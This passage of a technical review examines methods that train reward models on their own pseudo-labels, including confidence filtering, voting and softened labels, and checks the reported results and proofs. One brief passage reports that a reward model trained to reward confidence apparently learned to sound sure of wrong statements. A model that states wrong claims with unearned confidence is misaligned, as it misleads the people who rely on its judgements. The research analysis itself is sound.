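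4. Start again from random values for the layer and the weights, and train on the labelled comparisons and the pseudo-labels together. A "good" label pushes the score above the user's cut-off, the point where the calibrator reaches 0.5, and a "bad" label pushes it below.

The two example pairs show what goes wrong without centring. The four answers score 0 (rejected), 1 (chosen), 100 (rejected) and 101 (chosen). The best-fitting curve that never falls gives a probability of 0 at a score of 0, 0.5 at both 1 and 100, and 1 at 101. If a third prompt produces scores around 200, the calibrator will label every answer to it "good" with complete confidence, including the poor ones. After centring, the chosen answers score 0.5 and the rejected ones −0.5, so the curve separates them cleanly.

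However, the penalty applies only to labelled pairs. The method relies on the model learning from those pairs to keep its scores on a common scale for prompts in the pool as well.

### Pseudo-labels with and without centring

Xu and colleagues tested centring and pseudo-labels separately and together on two datasets, with two settings each. HelpSteer2 has human ratings for five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, which the researchers used to simulate users who weight these qualities differently. The simulated users differ more sharply in the second setting. Reddit TLDR has real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and its two settings use 100 and 150 labelled examples per person. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for "seen" users, whose comparisons were part of the main training.

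| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, sharper differences | Reddit, 100 examples | Reddit, 150 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled pairs only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| With centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| With pseudo-labels | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| With both | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Centring alone changed almost nothing, as we would expect when the test compares two answers to the same prompt. Adding confident pseudo-labels lowered test performance by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without centring, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Both cases used a confidence filter, so filtering did not prevent the drop when the confidence came from scores on different scales.

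It's less clear how centring helps. There is little direct evidence that it makes the confident labels more accurate. On HelpSteer2, accuracy among the most confident tenth of labels rose by 2.2 points. On Reddit, where centring made the biggest difference to the final result, that accuracy fell by 1.2 points, give or take 3.7. Some of the harm from not centring may instead come from the training step. Without centring, even a correct "good" label can force the model to move a whole prompt's scores past the cut-off, which disturbs what it has learned from the pairs.

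The pseudo-labels helped less for new users, whose few comparisons the method uses only after the main training. With centring, they added 0 to 0.6 points, and only one of the four gains was clearly distinguishable from zero.

In the full comparison, PerSPL had the highest average accuracy of eight methods on all four of the paper's benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, which records real users' choices between chatbot answers, it reached 82.0%, compared with 79.8% for LoRe, a method with the same kind of small layer but no pseudo-labels. The fixed reward model without personalisation scored 78.6%. This test had only 38 users. Xu and colleagues didn't compare PerSPL with SSRM, which can't learn from single answers.

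### The threshold and the source of the answers

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison missing from SSRM, but only on the harder HelpSteer2 setting, where they varied the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.5, the method labels almost the whole pool, which is close to having no filter. Accuracy differed by at most 0.30 points across the five thresholds, and was 0.19 points lower at 0.5 than at the main setting of 0.6. Accuracy varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so the filter made no clear difference.

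A filter could still help in other settings. Pseudo-labels added less than half a point here, which left little for any selection rule to improve, and they were used to train only a small layer on top of a strong reward model. But of the two papers, this one tests filtering more directly, and its results don't support the idea that self-training works because uncertain labels are dropped.

The source of the answers in the unlabelled pool mattered more. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, Xu and colleagues took labelled comparisons of answers from six language models and flipped a fifth of the labels, because accuracy with clean labels was already near its maximum. They then replaced part of the unlabelled pool with answers from two other models, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. The gains are in percentage points over the same method without pseudo-labels, which scored 81.5%.

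| Share of the pool from the two other models | Gain from pseudo-labels | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.21 | 2.58 to 3.82 |
| 25% | 3.07 | 2.31 to 3.73 |
| 50% | 2.14 | 1.32 to 2.90 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 0.57 to 1.84 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 0.10 to 1.18 |

When all the pool's answers came from unfamiliar models, the average gain shrank by four fifths but stayed above zero. Only seen users benefited, gaining 1.5 points, while new users lost 0.2. A calibrator learns what a score means from the answers the user has compared, and the same score may mean something different for a model with another style. Developers usually generate new answers with their latest language model, but their human labels date from an older one, so they should expect the smaller gains at the bottom of the table unless they also collect some new comparisons.

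## From clear pairs to close ones: Self-Evolved Reward Learning

SSRM keeps a fixed threshold, but Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* that a reward model should start with clear pairs and move on to harder ones as it improves. The rules of their method, SER, never select the pairs that the model is least certain about, although the progression resembles confidence filtering followed by hard-example mining.

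### The two rules

SER uses a scalar reward model. A logistic function turns each answer's score into a number between 0 and 1, which Huang and colleagues treat as the probability that the answer is good. In each round, the model scores both answers in every unlabelled pair. The scores then determine what happens next:

1. The good–bad rule: if enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, train on those pairs.
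2. The gap rule: otherwise, if enough pairs have scores at least 0.3 apart, train on the pairs whose scores differ by more than a set gap.
3. If neither condition holds, stop.

On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, about 600 pairs count as enough. This test counts confident predictions without checking whether they are right, so an overconfident model passes it easily.

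Three invented pairs show how the rules work, with 0.3 as the gap throughout. The last column shows the result of inverting the logistic function to recover the raw scores, then applying the Bradley–Terry formula to them.

| Scores | Gap | Good–bad rule | Gap rule | Implied confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.16 | passes | fails | 0.66 |
| 0.90 and 0.58 | 0.32 | fails | passes | 0.87 |
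| 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.02 | fails | fails | 0.52 |

### What SER means by "hard"

If a pair passes the gap rule but not the good–bad rule, its scores must both be above 0.45 or both below 0.55. Roughly speaking, the model rates both answers as good or both as bad. Huang and colleagues call such pairs hard because ranking two good answers takes finer judgement than telling a good answer from a bad one.

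That may be true of the task, but the gap rule selects only pairs that the model already scores far apart. When SER moves on to "hard" pairs, it requires a larger gap than before. The good–bad rule can admit a pair with a gap just over 0.1, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.60. A pair that passes only the gap rule has an implied confidence of at least 0.79, almost the same as SSRM's threshold of 0.8.

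A pair with a gap of 0.1 or less can't pass either rule. A later round can select it only if training has widened the gap, and by then the model is no longer uncertain about it. SER is therefore a sequence of confidence filters. Because the logistic function compresses high scores, these filters can also reject pairs the model is confident about. Two answers at 0.99 and 0.90 fail both rules, even though their raw scores imply a confidence of 0.92 that the first is better.

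It's also unclear what the line between good and bad means. SER trains only on comparisons, with the loss

loss = max(0, target gap − (score of chosen − score of rejected))

If both answers scored 0.1 higher, the pair at 0.58 and 0.42 would move to 0.68 and 0.52. The loss would be the same, but the pair would fail both rules. Xu and colleagues centre their scores to avoid this problem, but SER has no such step. Some of its "hard" pairs may come from prompts where the model scores every answer highly.

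Confident labels are also more useful under this loss than under the logistic loss, whose push shrinks gradually as confidence rises. Here the push is the same size for every pair until the gap reaches the target, and zero after that. If a calibrated model is right with probability p, the expected push towards the truth is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.9 at 0.95. The target has to be wide enough, though, because with a target gap of 0.3, pairs that pass the gap rule would produce no push at the start of a round.

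### Results with 15% of the labels

Huang and colleagues tested SER on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (chatbot answers that GPT-4 rated), Summarize (people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts) and StackOverflow (answers ranked by users' votes). The main models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B. Each seed model trained on 15% of the labels, and the other pairs served as the unlabelled pool.

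SER raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 7.88 percentage points on average, and ended about 0.3 points below models trained on all the labels. The gains were smaller on StackOverflow, at 1.3 points for Mistral, 1.8 for Llama 3 and 4.1 for Llama 2. StackOverflow is by far the largest dataset, so 15% of its labels were already enough to train a strong seed model.

The results for Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF include some useful variations.

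| Training | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 15% of the human labels, no self-training | 56.9 |
| 15% of the labels from GPT-4o, then SER | 67.6 |
| 15% of the human labels, then SER | 68.6 |
| All human labels | 70.5 |
| 60% of the human labels, then SER | 71.8 |

SER closed 86% of the gap between the seed model and the fully labelled one. Replacing the human labels with labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model, lowered the score by only about one point.

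The 60% result is the most surprising because the model did better than one trained on every human label. Some human labels in HH-RLHF may be worse than the model's own. As the second section showed, an outside label is better only if its accuracy exceeds the model's confidence, and a confidence filter keeps the pairs where an outside label is least likely to be better. But SER also trains for several rounds, which may have helped too. The paper doesn't report how a model with 60% of the human labels does without SER, so we don't know how much the pseudo-labels contributed.

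Huang and colleagues tried three values for each threshold. For the good–bad rule, they tried upper limits of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 and lower limits of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. For the gap, they tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They chose the loosest value each time because it gave the most consistent improvement. This suggests that stricter filtering didn't help, although they didn't test training on every pseudo-label.

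### What the third round adds

The first two rounds used the good–bad rule and the third used the gap rule. The first round raised accuracy by 4.54 points on average, and the second helped least. For Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback, the second round lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose again in the third round, approaching or passing that of the models trained on fully labelled data.

Huang and colleagues conclude that clear pairs had stopped helping and that the model needed more ambiguous ones. However, the third round changed the selection rule, the training data and the total training time all at once, so new pairs might have helped regardless of how they were selected. Each round also retrains on data from earlier rounds, so part of the gain could come from repetition. Even the first round's gain could have this explanation, since the seed model was only 56.9% accurate and might have improved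 with more training on its original human labels.

Huang and colleagues could have isolated the effect of harder pairs by running three versions of the third round from the same second-round model, each with the same number of pairs and training steps. One version would use the gap rule, another would use randomly drawn pairs, and the last would use the pairs with the smallest gaps.

Self-Evolved Reward Learning also reports that the third round widened the score gaps between answers of similar quality. But the loss falls as these gaps widen, whether or not the labels are right, so this alone doesn't show that the model got better at judging answers.

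### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that SER's accuracy never falls from one round to the next. They assume that the seed model is right more than half of the time, and that the model's confident predictions are too in every round. They then state that training on these predictions reinforces correct ones, so accuracy can't fall.

That step doesn't follow. Suppose a model judges 1,000 answers as good or bad and gets 70% right. It is confident about 500 of them and gets 275 of those right, or 55%, along with 425 of the other 500. The confident labels then contain 225 mistakes. If many of these mistakes come from a habit of rating long answers as good, training on the confident labels can strengthen the habit and spread it to the other 500 answers. If that turns 50 correct judgements into mistakes, overall accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, even though both assumptions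 still hold.

The example is deliberately unfavourable, since confident predictions are normally more accurate than others. But even confident labels that are 90% accurate don't guarantee an improvement, because the theorem has no assumption about how training on them affects other examples. The theorem also applies only to judgements of single answers, so it doesn't cover the gap rule, which compares two. Huang and colleagues write that SER still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

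### RewardBench and the trained language models

The RewardBench averages that Huang and colleagues report don't match their category scores. For Llama 3 with SER, the four categories average 74.6%, but the paper reports 72.3%. For the same model with all labels, the categories average 73.3%, but the paper reports 75.9%. SER is ahead when the averages are recalculated from the category scores and behind in the reported averages, so the accuracy on held-out pairs is safer to rely on.

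If the category scores themselves are right, SER avoided the decline on Chat Hard that He and colleagues saw in PairRM. Accuracy in that category rose from 44.1% to 58.2% for Llama 3, from 51.3% to 57.1% for Mistral and from 45.2% to 52.7% for Llama 2. The paper compares only the seed and final models, so the improvement may have come before the third round.

Huang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o then compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. On HH-RLHF, Llama 3 trained with the SER reward model won 28% of comparisons against the same language model before reinforcement learning and lost 17%. Against a version trained with the reward model that used fully labelled data, it won 22% and lost 24%. Mistral won 18% and lost 11% in the first comparison, and won 19% and lost 16% in the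 second.

On StackOverflow, the SER versions of four models, including one with 70 billion parameters, won slightly more often than they lost against the fully labelled versions. These results suggest that a SER reward model can largely replace a fully labelled one. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from self-training, because Huang and colleagues didn't train a language model with the seed reward model for comparison.

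### Direct comparisons of confident and uncertain pseudo-labels

No study published by December 2026 appears to have trained a reward model on its own labels for the pairs it is least certain about and compared the result with training on confident labels. Recent methods still select confident labels, as Xu and colleagues do. *LEASE* (2024), which learns from comparisons of recorded behaviour, also requires several reward models to agree.

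The closest test for reward models is *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024). A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. This created new pairs with a wide margin instead of filtering existing ones. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts, where every model also trained on half of the human labels. The win rate compares the summary that each reward model ranked highest out of 64 with a single ordinary summary.

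| Added pseudo-labelled pairs | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two random answers | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| The best answer and a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| The best answer and the worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Self-training on random pairs slightly reduced accuracy, while self-training on best-and-worst pairs raised it. Filtering those pairs by confidence raised it further. These results are the best evidence that confident pairs are more useful than unselected ones when a reward model supplies the labels.

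However, a wide margin can't be the whole explanation. The best answer and a random one should also differ more than two random answers do, but those pairs gave the lowest accuracy. A pairwise model with 72.5% accuracy labelled the pairs, while the trained models were scalar. The best result only matched the labelling model's accuracy. Pace and colleagues didn't test the closest pairs, which they suggest may still be useful if people label them.

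Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) directly compared easy and hard pseudo-labels in *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Text Classification with Few Labels*. They trained a classifier on 30 labelled examples per class for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then ran it 30 times on each unlabelled text with dropout on, and treated a text as hard if the runs disagreed. Their method drew texts at random, favouring either easy or hard ones, while balancing the classes and giving stable predictions more weight. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five datasets. The classifier scored 80.85% without pseudo-labels and 87.34% with ordinary self-training on texts drawn uniformly.

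| | Favouring easy texts | Favouring hard texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 91.00 | 90.02 |
| Without extra weight on stable predictions | 89.96 | 89.57 |
| Strict ranking, no class balance | 89.78 | 88.27 |

Easy texts had a higher average in every row, though by at most 1.5 points. The gap was much larger on SST, a set of film reviews, where the hard version with strict ranking scored 80.45%, compared with 87.33% for the easy version and 84.81% for uniform selection. Mukherjee and Awadallah explain that hard examples often have wrong pseudo-labels.

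In the full method, the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The easy version weights each text by one minus the measure of disagreement, which can't exceed 0.69 with two classes, so even the most uncertain text gets at least 31% of the weight of the most certain one. High disagreement also differs from a small margin. If all 30 runs give a text a probability of 0.5, the margin is zero, but the runs agree perfectly and the text counts as easy.

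In machine translation, by contrast, uncertain examples helped more. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training Sampling with Monolingual Data Uncertainty for Neural Machine Translation*, sorted 40 million English sentences into five equal groups by uncertainty. A large model translated them into German, and a smaller one trained on each group in turn. The smaller model's translation quality tended to rise from the most certain group to the fourth, then dropped with the most uncertain group, which probably contained more wrong translations.

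Jiao and colleagues then sampled uncertain sentences more often, with a penalty on the most uncertain. In a larger experiment, they compared this method with random sampling using BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Their method scored 38.4 for German, compared with 37.3 for random sampling, and 41.3 for Chinese, compared with 40.7.

They measure uncertainty with a dictionary built from human translations, not with the translation model's confidence. A sentence counts as uncertain if its words have many possible translations, so a model may still translate it correctly and with confidence. Pseudo-labels in translation also contain much more information than preference labels. A translated sentence with one wrong word can still teach a model the other words, but a preference label records a single choice, which is either right or wrong.

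## Judging a label by agreement instead of confidence

Confidence is hard to interpret in a generative reward model, which writes a critique before its verdict. The critique often determines the verdict, so the model may give "A" a probability near 1 even though a second critique of the same pair would have led to "B". Several recent methods therefore check whether a label is stable. They compare repeated samples from one model, or the current model's judgement with an earlier one. Some keep doubtful pairs in training with softened labels.

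### What a vote can correct

Suppose a reward model judges each of 100 pairs many times, and the majority verdict becomes the pseudo-label.

| Pairs | Samples with the right verdict | Majority verdict | Agreement with the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 90% | right | 90% |
| 20 | 60% | right | 60% |
| 20 | 10% | wrong | 90% |

A single sample is right on 68 pairs on average, while the vote is right on 80. Voting removes the randomness of sampling, but it can't help on pairs where the model usually reaches the wrong verdict. A filter that requires 80% agreement would lower the accuracy of the remaining labels here, because it drops 20 correct labels and keeps all 20 wrong ones.

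The share of votes is also a kind of confidence, averaged over many critiques. It needs calibration just as an ordinary probability does.

### GRAM-R²: a vote followed by a confidence filter

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, use both voting and confidence. They first trained a separate model with 14 billion parameters to explain why a given answer is better, using 40,500 pairs with feedback written by people. This model wrote reasons for a million labelled pairs that had none, and the reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, learned from the result. Three rounds of self-training followed, each starting with 750,000 unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The denoising rule has three parts:

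1. The reward model judges each pair several times, and the majority verdict becomes the label.
2. Simple checks remove examples that are longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), break the required format or lack a reason for the label.
3. Of the remaining pairs, the 500,000 with the highest confidence stay.

The second model writes four candidate reasons for each label, and the best one goes into training. The ranking uses

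score = −log P(reason given the pair and label) / log P(reason alone)

A reason with a log-probability of −40 given the pair and −80 alone scores −0.5. A stock phrase with log-probabilities of −40 and −50 scores −0.8, so it ranks lower. The score favours reasons that are specific to the pair, but it does not test whether the label is correct. If the label is wrong, the second model generates reasons for the wrong answer.

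Wang and colleagues report no test without the vote, but the finished model's results on RM-Bench give indirect evidence of its effect. RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle faults and ignore style. Taking 16 votes per pair raised the finished model's accuracy only from 85.7% to 86.1%, so voting probably changed few pseudo-labels.

They did vary the confidence filter, and keeping 500,000 pairs per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000 on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Since 700,000 is nearly the whole pool, this suggests that dropping the least confident pairs helps even though it shrinks the training set. However, they chose this size using the same two benchmarks as for their main results.

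The unlabelled data seem to have helped mostly through the written reasons.

| Training of the 8B model | RM-Bench accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| A million labelled pairs, no reasons | 79.2 |
| Labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs, no reasons | 80.4 |
| Pseudo-labelled pairs with reasons, without the million labelled pairs | 82.6 |
| Both, with the reward model's own reasons for the pseudo-labels | 84.1 |
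| Full method | 85.7 |

The 1.5 million pseudo-labels without reasons added about one point, and some of that gain may come from GRAM-R²'s final training on the 40,500 pairs with human feedback. Including reasons added another five points. A reason contains much more information than a choice between A and B, and these reasons came from a larger model that had learned from human explanations. The full method therefore partly transfers that model's knowledge.

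### ConsistRM: a vote with a memory

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, add the pair's earlier labels to the vote. Their generative reward model judges each pair eight times. A verdict y is +1 if the second answer is better and −1 if the first is. The label is then

current = average of the eight verdicts

memory = average of the pair's earlier labels

label = sign(current + memory)

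If the sum is zero, the label is 0 and the pair gets no reward in that round. Otherwise, each sample gets +1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

Suppose a pair's earlier labels are +1 and 0, so the memory is 0.5. Three of the new samples favour the second answer and five favour the first, which gives a current vote of (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25. The memory and the current vote add up to +0.25, so the label is "second answer". The three samples in the minority earn +1 and the other five earn −1.

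These formulas give a pair's first label great weight. If all earlier labels are +1, the memory is 1, and eight verdicts of −1 only bring the sum to zero. If fewer than eight verdicts are −1, the label stays at +1 and training penalises the samples that disagree. A unanimous vote against the label only changes it to 0, and flipping it to −1 in the next round then takes a majority of at least seven to one. The memory therefore prevents a single round from flipping the first label, whether that label is right or wrong.

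Another model measures how similar the eight critiques are. Samples get an extra 0.1 if they match the label and their critiques most resemble the others. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
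| Majority vote of current samples | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Vote with memory | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Vote with memory, plus critique reward | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Labels from the vote with memory were about as useful as human labels. The full method did better than human labels, but Liang and colleagues didn't combine human labels with the critique reward, so the advantage may have nothing to do with the labels.

Removing the memory from the full method lowered the 8B model's score to 70.4%, slightly below its starting score. Removing the current vote instead lowered it much less, to 72.3%. The first result is odd, because a plain majority vote without the critique reward scored 71.7%. Either rewarding similar critiques lowers the score when the labels are less stable, or scores vary by about a point from run to run.

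One experiment compares agreement with confidence directly. The 4B model's average score on RewardBench and JudgeBench was 66.7% without a critique reward and 68.2% with the reward for similar critiques. Two versions that instead based the reward on the model's confidence in the words of its critique scored 65.4% and 65.5%. Almost all of the difference between the similarity and confidence rewards came from JudgeBench. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model trained for confidence learned to sound sure of wrong statements.

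The method also uses human labels to select its training data. Before training, Liang and colleagues removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, which left 12,098 pairs for the 8B model. This filtering is hard-example mining with human labels, although the training itself used pseudo-labels.

### Softened labels

A developer can also keep a doubtful pair and weaken its label. As explained in the second section, a soft label equal to the model's own probability provides no training signal, so the measure of doubt must come from another source. Two methods do this for language models that judge their own answers, using the margin that DPO implies.

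In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The model then wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts, labelled the pairs itself and trained on them once with DPO. Two more rounds followed, with 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. In each batch, pairs with confidence in the lowest 10% of recent values got a label of 0.9 instead of 1.

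That confidence comes from comparing the model in training with a copy from the start of the round. The two are identical at first, so every pair starts with a confidence of 0.5, and the softening begins only after a fifth of the training. Since the model sees each pair once, its margin on a new pair reflects only what it has learned from other pairs in the round. Low confidence means that the labels on those other pairs support the opposite label for this one, much as in the correction by neighbours in the second section.

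Kim and colleagues also extrapolate the model's raw outputs. They take the change since the start of the round and extend it by a half in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. The result approximates a model with more training, and they use its confidence to choose which labels to soften.

They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers for 805 instructions. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

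| | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 7.58 | 4.72 | 901 |
| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 1,802 |
| Round 1 | 11.88 | 12.95 | 2,150 |
| Round 2 | 16.23 | 19.94 | 2,749 |
| Round 3 | 15.39 | 21.13 | – |

In the third round, the win rate rose but the length-controlled win rate fell. Kim and colleagues stopped at two rounds with Llama 3 and Phi-3 because the earlier experiment had improved only through the second round.

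Softening contributed little of the gain. Without it, the final length-controlled win rate was 14.41%. Softening raised it to 14.70%, and extrapolation to 15.39%. With three different sets of 2,000 labelled pairs, the rate after two rounds ranged from 13.77% to 16.38%, so an improvement of one point could be chance. A large effect would be surprising anyway, because changing the label from 1 to 0.9 at a confidence of 0.5 only reduces the push on the margin from 0.5 to 0.4, and only about a tenth of the pairs are affected.

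Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, soften labels by comparing successive rounds. In plain self-rewarding, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, ranks them itself and trains on the ranking with DPO. CREAM has the previous round's model rank the same answers, and turns the agreement between the two rankings into a consistency rate C. The loss is

C × (loss for the label) + (1 − C) × (loss for the opposite label)

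If the two models agree on 80% of comparisons, C is 0.8. The push on the margin is 0.8 minus the model's confidence, so it is 0.3 at a confidence of 0.5 and zero at 0.8. Above 0.8, training narrows the margin, whereas a hard label would keep widening it.

Wang and colleagues derive this loss from a penalty on certainty. A penalty with weight λ has the same effect as a soft label of (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), which falls from 1 towards 0.5 as λ grows. The penalty matters most for answers of similar quality, where a hard label trains the model to favor one.

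The CREAM paper reports that the gains from plain self-rewarding can shrink or disappear after several rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters, and suggests that accumulating errors in the rankings may be the cause. In its experiments with Llama 3, performance mostly fell in the later rounds with plain self-rewarding but kept improving with CREAM.

Agreement between rounds also depends on how much the model has changed. If a round of training had no effect, the two rankings would be identical and C would be 1, however bad the rankings were. CREAM's labels are therefore softest when the model is changing quickly, and they become harder as it changes less.

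### SAVE: grading answers against an anchor

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a scalar reward model while it is supervising a language model's reinforcement learning. Their method, SAVE, has the language model write 16 answers to each prompt. A small extra layer in the reward model predicts the average score of those answers from the prompt alone. SAVE labels answers that score above this prediction, called the anchor, as good and those below it as bad. It skips any prompt whose answers all fall on one side.

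SAVE initially drops answers whose scores are close to the anchor. It keeps an answer when the logistic function of |a| reaches a threshold, where a is the answer's score minus the anchor. The threshold starts at 0.75, which requires |a| to be at least 1.1, and falls to 0.5 halfway through training. Every answer passes at 0.5, so there is no filter in the second half.

The loss then determines how much each answer counts. With n good answers, its gradient gives these pushes on the scores:

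push on a good answer = 1/n − e^a / (1 + sum of e^a over the good answers)

push on a bad answer = −e^a / (1 + sum of e^a over the bad answers)

The table applies them to six invented answers to one prompt.

| Score minus anchor | Push at the start of training | Push in the second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +3.0 | +0.05 | −0.46 |
| +1.0 | dropped | +0.23 |
| +0.5 | dropped | +0.27 |
| −0.5 | dropped | −0.30 |
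| −1.0 | dropped | −0.18 |
| −3.0 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

SAVE begins as a confidence filter and ends closer to hard-example mining. At first it uses only clear cases, which barely change the scores. Once the filter loosens, training pushes doubtful answers near the anchor away from it most strongly. The loss also favours equal scores among the good answers, so it pulls the best one down towards the others.

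Training started from a strong public reward model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the model's average score on six benchmarks after training with answers from two language models.

| Training | Answers from a 3B model | Answers from a 4B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring answer against the lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
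| Actual average score as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE without the falling threshold | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The improvement is small. SAVE beat further training on existing labels by 0.3 and 0.9 points. With the 4B model, its score ranged from 76.5 to 77.3 depending on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. But the reward model did become somewhat more useful. A new language model trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original reward model.

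Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gained almost nothing, although best-and-worst pairs had helped in the experiment by Pace and colleagues described in the previous section. In that experiment, a different model supplied the labels. Here the reward model continues training on pairs whose answers it already scores far apart, so the logistic loss produces only a small gradient.

Using the actual average as the anchor made results much worse. A likely reason is that some answers always fall below the average, so the model is trained to treat them as bad even when all 16 are equally good. A predicted anchor can lie below the whole group. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", score 7.47 and 7.72 and the anchor is 5.38. Both count as good, while the highest-against-lowest method would train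 the model to prefer one of them. But if these are the highest and lowest scores, the true average lies between them, so an accurate anchor would also have separated them, and SAVE avoided the mistake here because its prediction was too low.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

If a reward model always picks the longer answer, its labels will agree perfectly across all eight samples and every round, however many are wrong. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work on such false consensus in majority voting and are the only group here to measure how often it occurs.

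ConsistRM compares its pseudo-labels with human labels. The pseudo-labels' accuracy rose from 80.3% at the start to 91.5% after 320 training steps, and about 9.5% of the training examples late in training had wrong labels. Removing those examples and retraining lowered the average benchmark score from 73.5% to 73.3%. This suggests that the wrong labels did little harm, or that the human labels for many of those pairs were themselves doubtful.

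However, the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with how the data was selected. The training set was roughly a third of HelpSteer3, after removing pairs that the model always got right. If the vote was right on 80% of the remaining pairs, it was right on about 94% of the full dataset, yet the same models scored only around 80% on RewardBench before training. More than 20% of the labels in the training set may therefore have been wrong.

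Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position, is easier to check, since a developer can swap the two answers. Before training, the 4B model judged 78.6% of RewardBench pairs correctly when it saw each pair in a single order, but only 69.7% correctly in both orders. After ConsistRM, the figures were 80.3% and 74.2%. The gap shrank from 8.9 points to 6.1, even though training on agreement could have strengthened the bias.

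In Spread Preference Annotation, by contrast, answers grew longer with each round. Checking the least confident tenth of pairs would not reveal a bias toward length, because a model that prefers long answers is confident about them. Comparing a model with its predecessor, as CREAM does, would also miss the bias if both models have it. Separately trained reward models may share fewer mistakes, and Skywork-Reward-V2, covered in the next section, uses agreement between such models.

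The safeguards in these methods mostly address errors that vary. ConsistRM's memory steadies the labels from round to round, and GRAM-R²'s checks catch malformed output. Kim and colleagues did target length, limiting the answers used for training to 300 tokens and, in a further experiment, subtracting a length penalty when labelling pairs. With the penalty, the average answer after two rounds was 2,448 characters instead of 2,749, still well above the 1,802 before self-training. The penalty also lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%.

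## Sending uncertain pairs to another judge

As the second section showed, a reward model learns almost nothing from its own labels on close pairs, but a correct outside label helps most on those pairs. Several methods therefore use the model to choose pairs and another judge to label them, an approach called active learning.

### The closest of 28 pairs

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 3 8B. They first trained it on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, then had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. They used Llama's own DPO margins to choose which pairs to send to the judge, PairRM, the small reward model from the SSRM experiments. They then trained Llama on PairRM's labels with DPO.

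Yang and colleagues either picked one of the 28 pairs for each prompt, or took a random pair for each prompt and then picked among the prompts. With both methods, the pairs with the smallest margins gave the highest win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, random pairs came second, and the pairs with the largest margins came last. PairRM and GPT-4 served as separate graders.

When they selected among prompts, adding the 5,000 closest pairs to the 15,000 with the largest margins clearly raised the win rate, but adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 closest clearly lowered it. Both additions produce the same 20,000 pairs, so the model did better when trained on only the 15,000 closest pairs than on all of them. Label noise can't explain the drop when PairRM is the grader, because PairRM also supplied the labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits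 to pairs on which it is already confident.

The language model's margins agreed with PairRM on only 54 to 55% of the closest pairs, compared with 61 to 63% of the pairs with the largest margins. If the model had labelled 5,000 of the closest pairs itself, around 2,300 labels would have been wrong, which is only slightly better than chance. The experiment therefore supports hard-example mining only with an outside judge. A confidence filter would have helped self-labelling only a little here, since more than a third of the labels on the large-margin pairs would also have been wrong.

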